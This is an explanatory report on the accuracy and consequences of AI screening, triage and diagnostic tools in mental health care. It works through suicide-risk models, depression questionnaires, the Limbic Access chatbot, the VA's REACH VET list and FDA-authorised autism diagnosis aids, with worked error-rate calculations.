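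They also calculated what a flag would mean in different populations. These are their figures for a likelihood ratio of 10, slightly above the best pooled result:

| Outcome within a year | Base rate | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
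| Repeat self-harm after hospital treatment for it | 16% | 66% |

The last row looks usable for predicting self-harm over a year, but a hospital deciding what to do tonight needs a shorter forecast, and the base rate is lower over shorter periods. About 6.5% of people who leave a psychiatric hospital harm themselves within a year, and 2.1% do so within four weeks. At the four-week rate, only 30% of flags would be correct even with a likelihood ratio of 20.

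### Adding a second test

A service can reduce false positives by giving flagged people a second test. Suppose all 2,200 people flagged in the depression cohort have an interview with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The interviewer confirms 765 of the 850 true cases and wrongly confirms 135 of the 1,350 false positives. Of the 900 people confirmed, 85% have depression.

The interview also increases the number of missed cases. The screen misses 150 people and the interview misses another 85, so 235 of the 1,000 go undetected. Because this rule requires two positive results, adding a test can lower sensitivity but cannot raise it.

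The calculation assumes that the two tests are independent once a person's true condition is known. Among people without depression, those the questionnaire wrongly flagged must be no more likely than the rest to be misdiagnosed in the interview, and a similar condition must hold among people with depression. This assumption is optimistic, because a tired, anxious person who scored high on the questionnaire will probably describe the same fatigue and poor sleep in the interview, and an interviewer who has seen the flag may be inclined to confirm it. If the interview cleared half of the false flags instead of 90%, 675 would remain and only 53% of the confirmed cases would be real. An AI interview that covers the same nine symptoms as the questionnaire is a particularly weak second test, because it is likely to repeat many of the questionnaire's mistakes.

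In the suicide cohort, an independent interview of the same quality would leave 36 true flags and about 100 false ones. That would raise the share of correct flags from 4% to 27%, which may be enough to justify a safety plan but would be a poor basis for admitting someone against their will.

### How net benefit weighs the two errors

Lowering the threshold for a flag finds more cases but also causes more false alarms. In *The validity and reliability of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening depression*, a study of primary care patients in Botswana, the PHQ-9 had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 47% at a cut-off of 5. At a cut-off of 10, its sensitivity was 69% and its specificity was 80%.

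To choose a threshold, a clinic must decide how many false alarms it would accept to find one more case. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, start from the threshold probability, the lowest probability of disease at which the next step is worth taking. A doctor who would interview patients with a 10% chance of depression, but not those with less, is willing to do ten interviews to find one case. Nine of the ten are unnecessary, so the doctor treats a missed case as nine times worse than an unnecessary interview.

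Net benefit uses that ratio as an exchange rate. In the version given in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, with n people screened and a threshold probability p:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × p / (1 − p)

For the depression cohort at a threshold probability of 10%, the net benefit is 0.085 − 0.135 × (1/9), or 0.07. Screening and then interviewing the flagged people is worth as much as finding, with no false alarms, 700 cases among the 10,000 people. Interviewing everyone would have a net benefit of zero, because at this threshold nine unnecessary interviews offset one case found, so the 9,000 unnecessary interviews would cancel the 1,000 cases found.

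A flag can be accurate enough to justify booking an interview but much too weak to justify starting a drug. Suppose the software started treatment on the flag alone, and a doctor would normally want at least a 50% chance of depression before treating. At that threshold probability, each false positive cancels out one true positive, and the net benefit is −0.05, which is worse than screening nobody. In this cohort, 39% of flagged people and 2% of unflagged people have depression. Acting on flags is therefore better than doing nothing only when the threshold probability is below 39%, and better than acting on everyone only when it is above 2%.

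Applying the Botswana results to 10,000 people, again with a 10% base rate, shows that no single cut-off is best for every purpose. The last three columns give net benefit per 10,000 people.

| PHQ-9 cut-off | Missed cases | False alarms | Next step worthwhile at 5% | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67 | 4,797 | 681 | 400 | −266 |
| 9 | 276 | 2,133 | 612 | 487 | 191 |
| 10 | 314 | 1,836 | 589 | 482 | 227 |
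| 11 | 400 | 1,656 | 513 | 416 | 186 |

If the next step is a short phone call that is worth making when the risk is at least 5%, the clinic should use a cut-off of 5. If it is a long specialist assessment that is worth doing only when the risk is at least 20%, the best of these cut-offs is 10.

The Botswana study favoured a cut-off of 9 because it gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, a common criterion. This method gives the same answer as maximising net benefit with the threshold probability set equal to the base rate. It therefore treats a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm when the base rate is 10%, and 199 times as bad when it is 0.5%, as in the suicide cohort. A clinic that uses the method should know that it is making this judgement, even though it might agree with either weighting.

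Vickers and colleagues also expect the threshold probability to vary between patients, since some worry more about a missed illness and others about unnecessary procedures. Software with one fixed cut-off gives these harms the same relative weight for every patient. The software also needs accurate probabilities, which a good AUC does not guarantee. If a model divided every estimate by ten, its AUC would not change, but a patient with a 40% risk would appear to have a 4% risk and might never be flagged.

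### The Vanderbilt figures

The Vanderbilt suicide model illustrates these trade-offs in a real hospital. Walsh and colleagues report its number needed to screen, which is one divided by the positive predictive value. In the highest-risk group, the model flagged 23 people for each one who had a recorded episode of suicidal thoughts within 30 days (about 4% of flags were correct) and 271 for each suicide attempt (0.4%). Overall, about one prediction in 900 preceded an attempt, so a flag roughly tripled the estimated risk but still left it very low.

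Walsh and colleagues call a number needed to screen of 271 feasible and compare it with 418 for cholesterol screening. The comparison is too favorable to the model, because the cholesterol figure is the number of people screened to prevent one cardiac death, whereas 271 is the number of people flagged for each attempt that happened. Nobody had yet shown that flagging people prevented attempts. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Clinical Decision Support to Prevent Suicide (CDS_PS)*, the registration of a later trial, makes the same mistake by defining the number needed to screen as the number of test results needed "to prevent one outcome".

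In the hospital's departments that did not already screen every patient for suicide risk, there were 58 suicide attempts among about 65,400 predictions. A threshold of 2% predicted risk would have produced 6,517 flags and caught 29 of the attempts. Lowering it to 1% would have doubled the flags and caught 17 more attempts, with 382 extra flags for each additional attempt caught. Lowering it again to 0.6% would have caught another 8, with 820 extra flags for each. In departments that already screened everyone, raising the threshold would not clearly have helped, because the top risk band had one attempt per 450 predictions and the band below it had one per 312, though each figure is based on ten attempts or fewer.

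The later trial used the 2% threshold in neurology clinics, where it produced 596 alerts. Vanderbilt University Medical Center reports that a review of its records found no suicidal thoughts or attempts among those patients in the next 30 days. If the original rate of one in 23 had held, about 26 of them would have had an episode of suicidal thoughts. Neurology outpatients may have a lower base rate, and the review would have missed anything that another hospital recorded. Either way, the hospital can't assume that the original rate holds in a new clinic.

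Walsh and Spittal disagree less than they seem to. Spittal and colleagues reject using these models to choose who gets hospital admission or intensive follow-up, and also to find cases. Walsh and colleagues want to pair their model with cheap, low-harm steps such as a face-to-face question about suicidal thoughts. If a clinician thinks that conversation is worthwhile at a 1% risk of suicidal thoughts, flags that are right 4% of the time have a positive net benefit. Admission would need a far higher probability. But the positive net benefit depends on the assumption that the conversation does some good, which needs to be tested in a trial that measures patients' outcomes.

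### Unequal errors between groups

A tool can have acceptable error rates overall and poor ones for a particular group. One study in Spittal and colleagues' review tested a suicide-risk model on 16,835 patients of an American Indian health service. The model flagged 37% of the people who harmed themselves within 90 days and 28% of those who did not, so a flag raised the estimated risk only from 1.9% to 2.5%.

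Questionnaires' error rates also differ between groups. Negeri and colleagues found that the PHQ-9's specificity was typically 3 percentage points higher for men than for women, and 5 points higher for people aged 60 or older than for younger people. If specificity were 85% for women and 88% for men, and the base rate were 10% for both, screening 10,000 of each would falsely flag 1,350 women and 1,080 men. For Spanish-language versions, *Validity of the Spanish-Language Patient Health Questionnaires 2 and 9* gives a pooled specificity of 75% in three studies with cut-offs of 10 or higher. Those studies also differed in their patients, so the translation may not be the cause. A language model trained on PHQ-9 scores could reproduce any of these differences.

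Walsh and colleagues broke down the Vanderbilt results by sex and race. There were 256 flags per attempt for men and 323 for women, and 176 for Black patients and 373 for White patients. Flags were correct about twice as often for Black patients, but this could be because the model underestimated their risk. Only those in the greatest danger would then have crossed the threshold, and more of the Black patients who later attempted suicide would have had no flag. Sensitivity by race would help to test this explanation, but only 18 Black patients and 64 White patients had a recorded attempt, so any estimate would be rough.

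A screen that is equally accurate in every group would still produce unequal results, because base rates differ. The UK committee's evidence review cites a 2022 survey in which 16% of adults in Great Britain reported more severe depressive symptoms, compared with 25% of adults in the most deprived areas of England and 28% of those aged 16 to 29. Suppose 25% of one group and 10% of another have depression, and a screen has 85% sensitivity and specificity in both. Of the people it flags, 65% in the first group and 39% in the second will have depression. Separate cut-offs could make those figures equal, but only by making sensitivity or specificity unequal. A service therefore has to decide which inequality matters most. If the main danger is that sick people go without care, it should compare sensitivity between groups first.

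### What each error costs

The usual harm of a false positive is an unnecessary assessment, sometimes followed by a diagnosis and treatment the person did not need. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care found no trials that measured these harms directly, so it inferred them from accuracy figures.

Clinicians act on positive results. The UK National Screening Committee cites a study that screened more than 60,000 people and found elevated depressive symptoms or suicidal thoughts in 7%. Within eight weeks, 70% of them had received an antidepressant, a referral or follow-up care. Some surely needed this care. But some studies suggest that only 10% to 12% of people with symptoms below the diagnostic threshold later develop a more severe disorder, so treating everyone with mild symptoms means treating many who would never have got worse. Telling people they may be ill can also affect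 them.

Some people counted as false positives are unwell. Many of the patients who scored 10 to 14 in the original PHQ-9 study had a depressive disorder other than major depression. Their flags count as errors in the accuracy figures, but an interview could still help them.

A missed case is a person who stays ill without treatment, or who dies. A low score can add to the danger if a clinician takes it as reassurance. A suicide model with a sensitivity of 45% would class 27 or 28 of the 50 people who die in the example as low risk. If a hospital gave follow-up care only to the flagged group, most of those who went on to die would get none.

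One argument for accepting this is economic. A simulation that Spittal and colleagues discuss found that, at 95% specificity, a programme of contact and follow-up could be cost-effective with a sensitivity of only 17%, and cognitive behavioural therapy with 36%. They reply that many people below the threshold could have benefited too. They would instead assess the needs of every patient treated in hospital for self-harm and offer effective aftercare, such as safety planning, without using a risk score to decide who gets it. That is convincing for a group small enough to assess in full, but less useful to a general hospital that sees hundreds of patients a day, the setting Walsh's team had in mind.

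### The dispute over routine depression screening

National bodies disagree about whether to screen adults who have no sign of depression. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an independent panel that grades preventive care, recommends screening all adults, including pregnant women and people over 65. Its *Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023) gives depression screening a B grade. *Screening for Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* reports that the panel was moderately certain of a moderate net benefit. The panel also recommends screening at ages 12 to 18, according to *Screening for depression and suicide risk in children and adolescents*, but found too little evidence for younger children. It found too little evidence on suicide-risk screening at any age.

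These grades determine which services most US insurers must cover without a copayment, according to AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026). In November 2026, the panel held its first meeting on recommendations since March 2025, with eight new members, and considered a draft on depression around childbirth.

Canada's task force came to the opposite conclusion in 2025 and made a strong recommendation against using a questionnaire and cut-off to screen all adults. One trial suggested that screening probably has little or no effect on symptoms or quality of life, and two others gave very uncertain results. The task force still wants doctors to ask about patients' well-being and watch for signs of depression. Its recommendation would not apply to the paralegal, because it excludes people who already have a mental health diagnosis.

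The United Kingdom does not recommend routine screening either. The UK National Screening Committee's *UK NSC consults on screening for depression in adults* (2026) summarises an evidence review that found only three new studies comparing screened and unscreened people. The committee proposed not revisiting the question until significant new evidence appears, and took comments until August 3, 2026.

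The largest of the three studies followed nearly five million people in Taiwan who had a health check that included two questions about depression, and a similar number who did not. The screened group was 63% more likely to start treatment for depression and 7% less likely to enter a psychiatric hospital. Suicide risk did not differ overall, but among people aged 65 or over it was higher in the screened group. Because people chose whether to attend, health-conscious habits could explain some of the difference in admissions, even after statistical adjustment.

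The other two were randomised trials in people with a recent physical illness. In 1,500 American patients with acute coronary disease, screening made no difference to quality of life or depression after 18 months, even when the researchers also made treatment available to everyone who screened positive. In 531 Dutch stroke patients, a nurse consultation that included screening slightly improved one measure of quality of life but not depression. Neither trial shows what would happen in ordinary primary care, though the American result is discouraging.

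The official bodies disagree mainly about how much evidence of benefit a health service needs before it screens everyone, and less about how accurate questionnaires are. Canada's task force recommends against a service when the demand on resources is certain and nobody has shown a benefit. The evidence from these trials makes that the stronger position for a health service with long waiting lists. It would be weaker where a clinic could promptly interview and treat everyone it flagged, although the American coronary trial offered something close to that.

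The UK National Screening Committee gives four reasons for its current advice against screening for depression, and more accurate AI would address only one of them, the large number of people whom the test would wrongly identify. The others are that screening may not reduce the harm depression does, that treating milder depression may not prevent severe depression later, and that nobody knows how well the health service identifies and manages depression in the patients it already sees.

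## AI triage: sorting patients before a clinician sees them

The dispute over routine screening concerns adults who have not asked for help. Triage software mostly handles people who have asked for help or are already patients, so the base rate is higher and a clinician's assessment is often due anyway. The software can add information to that assessment, change how soon it happens, or send the patient elsewhere so that it never happens. A clinician should discover any mistake at the assessment, so triage is less safe when the software delays or prevents it.

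### A referral through Limbic Access

NHS Talking Therapies is England's public programme of psychological treatment for anxiety and depression. Patients can refer themselves, and at some services they can do it through Limbic Access, a chatbot on the service's website made by the London company Limbic. *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues, 2023) describes how the chatbot worked in nine services that the provider Everyturn Mental Health ran in 2021 and 2022.

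Suppose the paralegal lived near one of them. The chatbot first checks only her age and address, and directs her elsewhere if the service does not cover her. It then collects the details the service needs for a referral. She can stop there and still be referred. If she continues, she describes her problem in her own words and completes the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, a seven-question anxiety scale, a scale of how much her symptoms disrupt her work and social life, and a few more screening questions. About 97% of patients continued.

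The software copies the patient's answers into her record at the service. The service uses her scores and any risk factors to decide how long her assessment should last, with longer appointments for severe or complicated cases. She can book a time in the chat. A clinician then reads her answers, interviews her and decides on treatment.

The current version of Limbic Access does more of the assessment itself. *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* (Mircea, McFadyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine learning model that infers the patient's most likely problems and chooses extra questionnaires, for panic disorder or social anxiety for example, when its prediction is uncertain. The clinician's report gives the patient's risk level, followed by the software's main and secondary suggestions. If a patient reports suicidal intent, the chatbot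 directs them to emergency services and sends a crisis alert to the mental health service. Limbic Access is now partly a diagnosis aid, and the clinician reads its suggestions before speaking with the patient.

### What the chatbot changed

Rollwage and colleagues studied 64,862 patients, comparing those who came through the chatbot with those who came by telephone, web form or a doctor's referral.

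| | Chatbot | Other routes |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 21,568 | 43,294 |
| Average length of assessment | 41.6 minutes | 54.4 minutes |
| Average wait for assessment | 15.2 days | 17.4 days |
| Average wait for treatment | 75.6 days | 80.6 days |
| Dropped out | 21.9% | 26.7% |
| Moved to a different level of treatment | 5.8% | 10.5% |
| Recovered, among those who finished treatment | 58% | 27.4% |

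Patients were not randomly assigned to a route, and those who used the chatbot had milder problems. The researchers adjusted for severity, measured by the level of treatment the service gave each patient. The service chose that level after the referral, so it is an imperfect guide to how ill people were when they first made contact. The researchers also had no ages or other personal details for the comparison group, and they accept that chatbot users may have been more motivated.

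To find out why the chatbot group did better, the researchers compared the 20,860 patients in it who gave full clinical information with the 686 who did not. The two sets of patients were similar in severity, age, gender, ethnicity, disability and previous treatment. Those who gave full information had shorter assessments, averaging 40.6 minutes compared with 52.8, and a higher recovery rate, 58.7% compared with 46.9%. They also waited five days less for an assessment, probably because only patients who answered all the questions could book directly.

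The shorter assessments may have a similar explanation. Once the service had a patient's scores, it could book a shorter appointment for a milder case, so some of the 12 minutes saved may come from scheduling rather than from clinicians being better prepared.

The recovery figures are harder to attribute to the clinical information. Of the patients who used the chatbot but gave their clinician no extra information, 46.9% recovered, nearly 20 percentage points more than through the other routes. Only 153 of them had finished treatment, so the figure is rough, but chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap that large. On these numbers, about two-thirds of the chatbot's apparent advantage in recovery was present without the clinical information. A pleasant first contact might explain some of that, but differences between people who choose a chatbot and people who don't seem a likelier explanation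 for most of it. Rollwage and colleagues reply that another study found higher recovery rates across whole services that used the tool than across matched services that did not. That is a fair point against selection as the only cause, but it doesn't make a doubling of recovery plausible.

The information also had no detectable effect on how many patients later changed treatment level, although the researchers present the fall from 10.5% to 5.8% as a sign of more accurate assessment. Axios' *New AI tools are helping doctors screen for mental health conditions* went further and reported that misdiagnosis was down, citing 45% fewer treatment changes. But patients can change treatment for reasons other than a wrong diagnosis. Limbic's co-founder, Ross Harper, also told Axios that the tool saves most clinicians 40 minutes per assessment, about three times the saving in the company's own study.

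Limbic developed the tool and employed several of the study's authors. Limbic researchers also worked on the 2026 study, a survey of 131 clinicians in nine services. The clinicians reported that when they had the chatbot's information, they felt better about assessments and found them easier and less mentally demanding, especially if they did many each week. They were recalling the past 30 days and knew which kind of assessment they were rating. Clinicians' morale matters in a service that struggles to keep staff, but the survey did not measure patient outcomes.

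### The same idea without AI

An Australian trial gives a better idea of how much time an advance questionnaire saves, because it randomised patients. Fernando, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the time-efficiency of initial mental health assessment (triaging)*, studied patients whose doctors had referred them to a public telephone service in New South Wales. Half were assigned to complete an online assessment before a clinician phoned them. It consisted mostly of checklists, with some free-text boxes, and filled in the clinician's template automatically. The paper doesn't describe any AI in the assessment.

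Calls averaged 20.8 minutes with the online assessment and 25.2 without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and between weeks, the saving was 3.3 minutes (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 5.9). In an earlier trial by the same team in an emergency department, the saving was nearly 10 minutes.

Even this estimate is uncertain, because the analysis excluded 44 of the 125 patients who completed the online route. In most of these cases, the clinician had opened a blank template and ignored the patient's answers, and the researchers could not recover the call times. Excluding them undoes some of the randomisation, since clinicians who followed the new procedure may have differed from those who did not. Three-quarters of the clinicians used the tool at most twice, so practice might have increased the saving. The trial also excluded patients who were suicidal or acutely distressed,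 for whom a triage error would be most dangerous.

Most patients in the Limbic study's comparison group arrived without questionnaire scores, so the study can't separate the effect of a conversational AI from the effect of asking standard questions early. A trial comparing the chatbot with an ordinary web form containing the same questionnaires would separate them, and a service considering buying the chatbot should want to see one.

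### Reordering a psychiatric waiting list

In October 2023, a hospital service in Kingston, Ontario, had 1,200 people waiting for outpatient psychiatry. The service tried AI triage on part of the list, as Stephenson, Eadie and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence and Online Psychotherapy Initiative to Improve Access*. Patients typed or spoke an account of their problems and completed questionnaires on depression, anxiety and suicide risk. The software analysed the text and scores, predicted whether the patient would complete a course of therapy, and recommended a level of care and an online therapy programme.

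The severity level determined how soon the patient should see a psychiatrist: within six months for mild cases, three months for moderate ones and one month for severe ones. The software could also abstain when it could not place a case, and those patients had a one-month target too. Everyone was offered online therapy with a human therapist while they waited.

A psychiatrist read the same material before seeing the software's recommendation. The software recommended the same level of care as the psychiatrist for 72 of the 101 patients, or 71%. Rating everyone as moderate would have matched the psychiatrist half the time. Agreement was lowest for the 18 patients the psychiatrist rated as severe. The software rated only three of them as severe and 12 as moderate, which would have changed those 12 patients' target from one month to three. The software did flag all three patients whom the clinical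 team considered at high risk, so it may be better at detecting an emergency than at recognising a severe illness.

The paper's abstract reports that 63% of patients whom the software assigned to lower-intensity care did not later need a psychiatrist. In the detailed results, 7 of 29 mild cases and 22 of 50 moderate cases did need one, so 50 of the 79 (63%) did not. These group sizes are closer to the psychiatrist's ratings (29 mild and 51 moderate) than to the software's (27 and 55), so the 63% seems to describe the psychiatrist's sorting rather than the software's.

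The other 29 patients saw a psychiatrist after an average of 11 weeks, which was within the target and much sooner than the seven months that patients in this part of the service had been waiting. The study has no long-term follow-up, so it can't show whether any of them got worse in those 11 weeks, or whether the 50 who never saw a psychiatrist stayed well. A therapist and a psychiatrist reviewed each patient's progress before deciding that an appointment was unnecessary. This is a safeguard, but they were judging response to therapy, and a patient can improve on a therapy programme while a condition such as bipolar disorder goes unrecognised.

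Stephenson and colleagues credit the programme with cutting the wait from seven months to two. The software probably doesn't account for all of that reduction, because the programme also brought in extra therapy and began by telephoning 294 people on the list. The hospital closed 83 files because the person did not respond or had left Ontario, and another 13 people declined care, so about a third of those telephoned left the list before any software assessed them. At least one author is affiliated with OPTT, the company behind the platform.

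### REACH VET: a monthly list of veterans at risk

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses a model that screens patients without a referral. REACH VET, short for Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment, has run across the VA's health system since 2017. Each month it scores everyone who has used that system in the past two years and lists the top 0.1% at each medical facility. Because the cut-off is based on rank rather than probability, the same score could put a veteran on the list at one hospital but not at another. At seven facilities that GAO's *Veteran Suicide* (2022) examined, the monthly list had between 16 and 46 names.

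A coordinator at each facility finds the clinician best placed to help each listed veteran. The clinician reviews the veteran's care, makes contact and offers changes, such as more frequent appointments or a safety plan. Being left off the list does not reduce a veteran's care. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the list included veterans whom the VA's other methods had not identified.

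The VA's own researchers published the main evaluation. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, had to deal with the fact that people reach such a list at their worst, and many would improve anyway. They used three comparisons:

1. They compared each listed veteran's six months before listing with the six months after. The share with a recorded suicide attempt fell by 10 percentage points.
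2. They made the same comparison for veterans just below the cut-off, whose share fell by 4 points. The listed group had therefore improved by 6 points more.
3. They applied the model to records from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed. Veterans who would have made the list then improved by 4 points more than those just below it, with no programme to help them.

The reduction was about 2 points (6 minus 4) before adjustment for age and sex, and 5 points after. Such a large change from a simple adjustment is a reason to treat the size of the effect with caution. Listed veterans also had fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits, and more of them received a new safety plan. The evaluation found no difference in deaths.

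Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, extended the follow-up to two years and again found no association with suicide. The estimated suicide rate was 8% lower with the programme, but the data were compatible with anything from 32% lower to 24% higher. They calculate that detecting a 10% difference over one year would take about 1.4 million patients, so the programme may save some lives even if no study of this kind can show it. Delivery was also incomplete at first, with staff reaching only 32% of the veterans on the list in March 2017 and 61% in December 2018.

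A larger limitation is the length of the list. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction*, applied the original model to five months of records from 2018. On average, 179 patients died by suicide in the 30 days after scoring, and 3.4 of them (about 2%) were on the list of about 6,276. Even if all 179 had been on the list, they would have made up less than 3% of it. The model did better on attempts and deaths together, with 325 of 2,236 on the list.

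Ronald Kessler, the Harvard researcher who helped refine the model, thinks the VA could use the same effort better. He says in Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025) that a different model applied only to recently hospitalised veterans would find three times as many of those who die by suicide. Some coordinators told the outlet that large caseloads and small teams made it hard to follow up with veterans who did not respond.

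The model's treatment of women drew the strongest public criticism. *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (2024), an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom The Fuller Project published in The Markup, found that the model gave extra weight to being "divorced and male" or "widowed and male", but did not give extra weight to any group of women. The model also left out military sexual trauma, which about one in three women and one in 50 men report to the VA. Matthew Miller, the VA's head of suicide prevention, said the agency had considered sexual trauma and found other variables more predictive.

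Both sides could be right, because more than 90% of the patients in the VA's evaluation were men. A factor that mainly affects women can add little to a model's overall accuracy in that group, so a procedure that keeps only the 61 most useful variables may drop it even if it matters a great deal for women. The VA would need to report the model's accuracy for women separately to settle whether it served them worse.

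The VA replaced the model in June 2025. According to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025), REACH VET 2.0 adds military sexual trauma and partner violence as predictors and drops race and ethnicity. *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*, a summary from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes a model with 650 predictors, built on the records of more than 7 million veterans, that finds more cases and performs equitably across demographic groups. Nextgov's *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026) lists the new model among the VA's current AI systems, alongside a planned tool to analyse calls to the veterans' crisis line. All the accuracy and outcome studies cited above concern the original model. A better list should help, but if it still covers only 0.1% of patients, it will leave out most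 of the veterans who die by suicide.

### Where a missed case goes unseen

How dangerous it is for triage software to underestimate a patient depends mainly on who will see that patient next, and when.

| What the software does | Example | If it underestimates a patient | Who can notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds information | Limbic Access | The clinician starts from a misleading report, perhaps in a shorter appointment | The clinician, at the assessment |
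| Reorders a queue | The Kingston programme, REACH VET | The patient waits longer or gets no extra contact | Whoever sees the patient next, if they are seen in time |
| Diverts people from assessment | A clinic that closes referrals below a score | The patient gets no assessment | Possibly nobody |

Adding information is the safest of these, provided the clinician still asks the questions the report seems to answer. But Limbic Access also reorders the queue a little, because patients who skip the clinical questions can't book directly and wait longer. When 32 former patients tried the chatbot, 12 found the list of questions long and potentially overwhelming, and 8 found the questions emotionally hard. Someone too unwell to finish them could wait several days longer, though the patients who skipped them in the main study were no more severely ill than the rest.

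When software reorders a queue, moving one patient up moves others back unless the service adds appointments. A mistake harms patients by delaying their care, and that delay should be compared with waits before the software was introduced. In Kingston, where people had been waiting seven months, a severely ill patient whom the software rated as moderate would still have had a target wait of three months. The same mistake would do much more harm in a clinic that already saw urgent cases within two weeks.

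A triage tool's mistakes can also be hard to count. Harris and colleagues could count the suicides REACH VET missed only because the VA links its records to national death certificates. McCarthy writes in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* that reports from the VA's own facilities identify about one in three suicides among veterans in its care. A service that relied on the deaths its staff heard about would miss most of them, and its triage tool would look much safer than it was.

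When software diverts patients from assessment, its mistakes can go completely unseen. Suppose a service receives 1,000 referrals, and its software sends 600 people to self-help material without an assessment, including 30 with severe depression. Clinicians interview the other 400, so the service can calculate how many of those needed care. It cannot calculate the software's sensitivity, because it does not know who was ill among the 600. Some of the 30 may refer themselves again or arrive at an emergency department, where staff may know nothing of the earlier referral. Others will give up, and the service's figures will not distinguish them from people who got better. If clinicians interviewed 60 of the 600, chosen at random, they would find about three of the severe cases, giving the service its first evidence that the software was missing people.

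## AI diagnosis, from clinician's aid to autonomous system

Triage software affects whether and when a patient sees a clinician, while diagnostic software proposes a diagnosis. In the United States, two companies have FDA authorisation for AI that helps clinicians diagnose autism in young children. Autism is in the DSM, and the FDA's documents report the right, wrong and missing answers in enough detail to compare the devices.

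### Cognoa: one score and two thresholds

Cognoa's aid, since renamed Canvas Dx, is a prescription product for children aged 18 to 72 months whose parent or clinician is worried about their development. According to the FDA's 2021 decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid*, a parent answers questions in an app and uploads videos of the child. Trained analysts watch the videos and answer questions about the child's behaviour. The child's clinician completes a third questionnaire, and a machine-learning model turns all the answers into a single number.

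The software compares that number with two thresholds. It reports "positive" if the number is above the upper threshold and "negative" if it is below the lower one. In between, the information doesn't support a reliable answer, so the software gives "no result". With a single threshold, every child would get an answer, including those whose numbers were just above or below it.

Cognoa tested the aid on 425 children at 14 sites. A specialist assessed each child against the DSM criteria, and a second specialist reviewed a video of the assessment. If they disagreed, a third reviewed it and the majority decided.

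| Software's result | Autistic | Not autistic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 15 | 78 |
| Negative | 1 | 56 | 57 |
| No result | 58 | 232 | 290 |
| Total | 122 | 303 | 425 |

The aid gave no result for 68% of the children. Among the rest, its sensitivity was 98% and its specificity 79%. The benefit of abstaining is clearest in the negative results, where only one in 57 was wrong. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Support Efficient and Early Autism Diagnosis*, a post about the trial, calls abstention an important safeguard.

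The drawback is that nearly half of the autistic children got no result, so the 98% figure applies only to the other 64. A clinician could also misread "no result" as mildly reassuring, but one in five children with no result were autistic. That is lower than the 29% in the whole study but far too high to end the assessment there. The FDA recommends further standardised testing for these children and argues that the result may speed up their referrals. It may, but families would still have to wait for the same scarce specialists.

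The FDA also weighed the 15 false positives, reasoning that these children already had some developmental concern and might benefit from autism services, even if their correct diagnosis came later. It also argued that US children receive an autism diagnosis at 4.3 years on average, compared with 2.8 years in the study. Much of that difference could come from the study itself, because it arranged the specialist assessments.

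The results may not apply to every clinic. The study excluded children with epilepsy, deafness, known genetic disorders and several other conditions, and the FDA warns that the aid may be unreliable for them. A positive result is also less likely to be correct in clinics where fewer children are autistic. If 10% of the children in a clinic were autistic and the aid otherwise performed as it did in the study, about 54% of its positive results would be correct, down from 81%.

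The FDA (2025) has since approved a plan that lets Cognoa change the thresholds, retrain the model and add questions without a new application, provided it stays within agreed limits. Cognoa expects better thresholds to give more children an answer without reducing accuracy. That is possible if the original thresholds were too cautious, but the children who would gain an answer are the ones who were hardest for the model to classify.

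### EarliPoint: a diagnosis from eye movements

EarliPoint, made by EarliTec Diagnostics, shows a child videos of social scenes and tracks where the child looks, 120 times a second. Software analyses the pattern and gives a diagnosis, along with three scores that estimate social disability, verbal ability and nonverbal ability. The first version, which the FDA cleared in 2022 for children aged 16 to 30 months, gave every child a positive or negative result.

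EarliTec's summary of that version, which Innolitics reproduces, reports a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 81% in 475 children. The expert clinicians who supplied the reference diagnoses also rated their certainty. For the 335 children whose experts were more than 80% certain, sensitivity was 78% and specificity 85%. For the other 140, the figures were 56% and 68%.

In that uncertain group, 65% of EarliPoint's positive results and 60% of its negative results matched the expert's diagnosis. About half the group had an autism diagnosis, so the test added little information. Some of the mismatches may be the experts' mistakes, since they were unsure of their diagnoses. But clinicians would most want a second opinion on these children, and these figures don't show whether EarliPoint provides a useful one.

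To show that EarliPoint was at least as good as Cognoa's aid, EarliTec recalculated the aid's accuracy, counting every "no result" as an error. The aid's sensitivity fell to 52% and its specificity to 19%. This is a fair measure of how many children get the right answer, but it counts a child who is sent for more tests as misdiagnosed. Counting correct results, errors and "no result" separately is more informative.

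| | Cognoa's aid | EarliPoint, 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 119 (28%) | 362 (76%) |
| Wrong answer | 16 (4%) | 113 (24%) |
| No answer | 290 (68%) | 0 |

The studies enrolled different children, so the comparison is rough. Still, the choice between the two devices depends heavily on what happens to a child for whom the device gives no answer. The lack of an answer from Cognoa's device does little harm if a specialist can see the child next month, but if the wait is two years, some clinicians might reasonably prefer the device that gives more answers and makes more mistakes.

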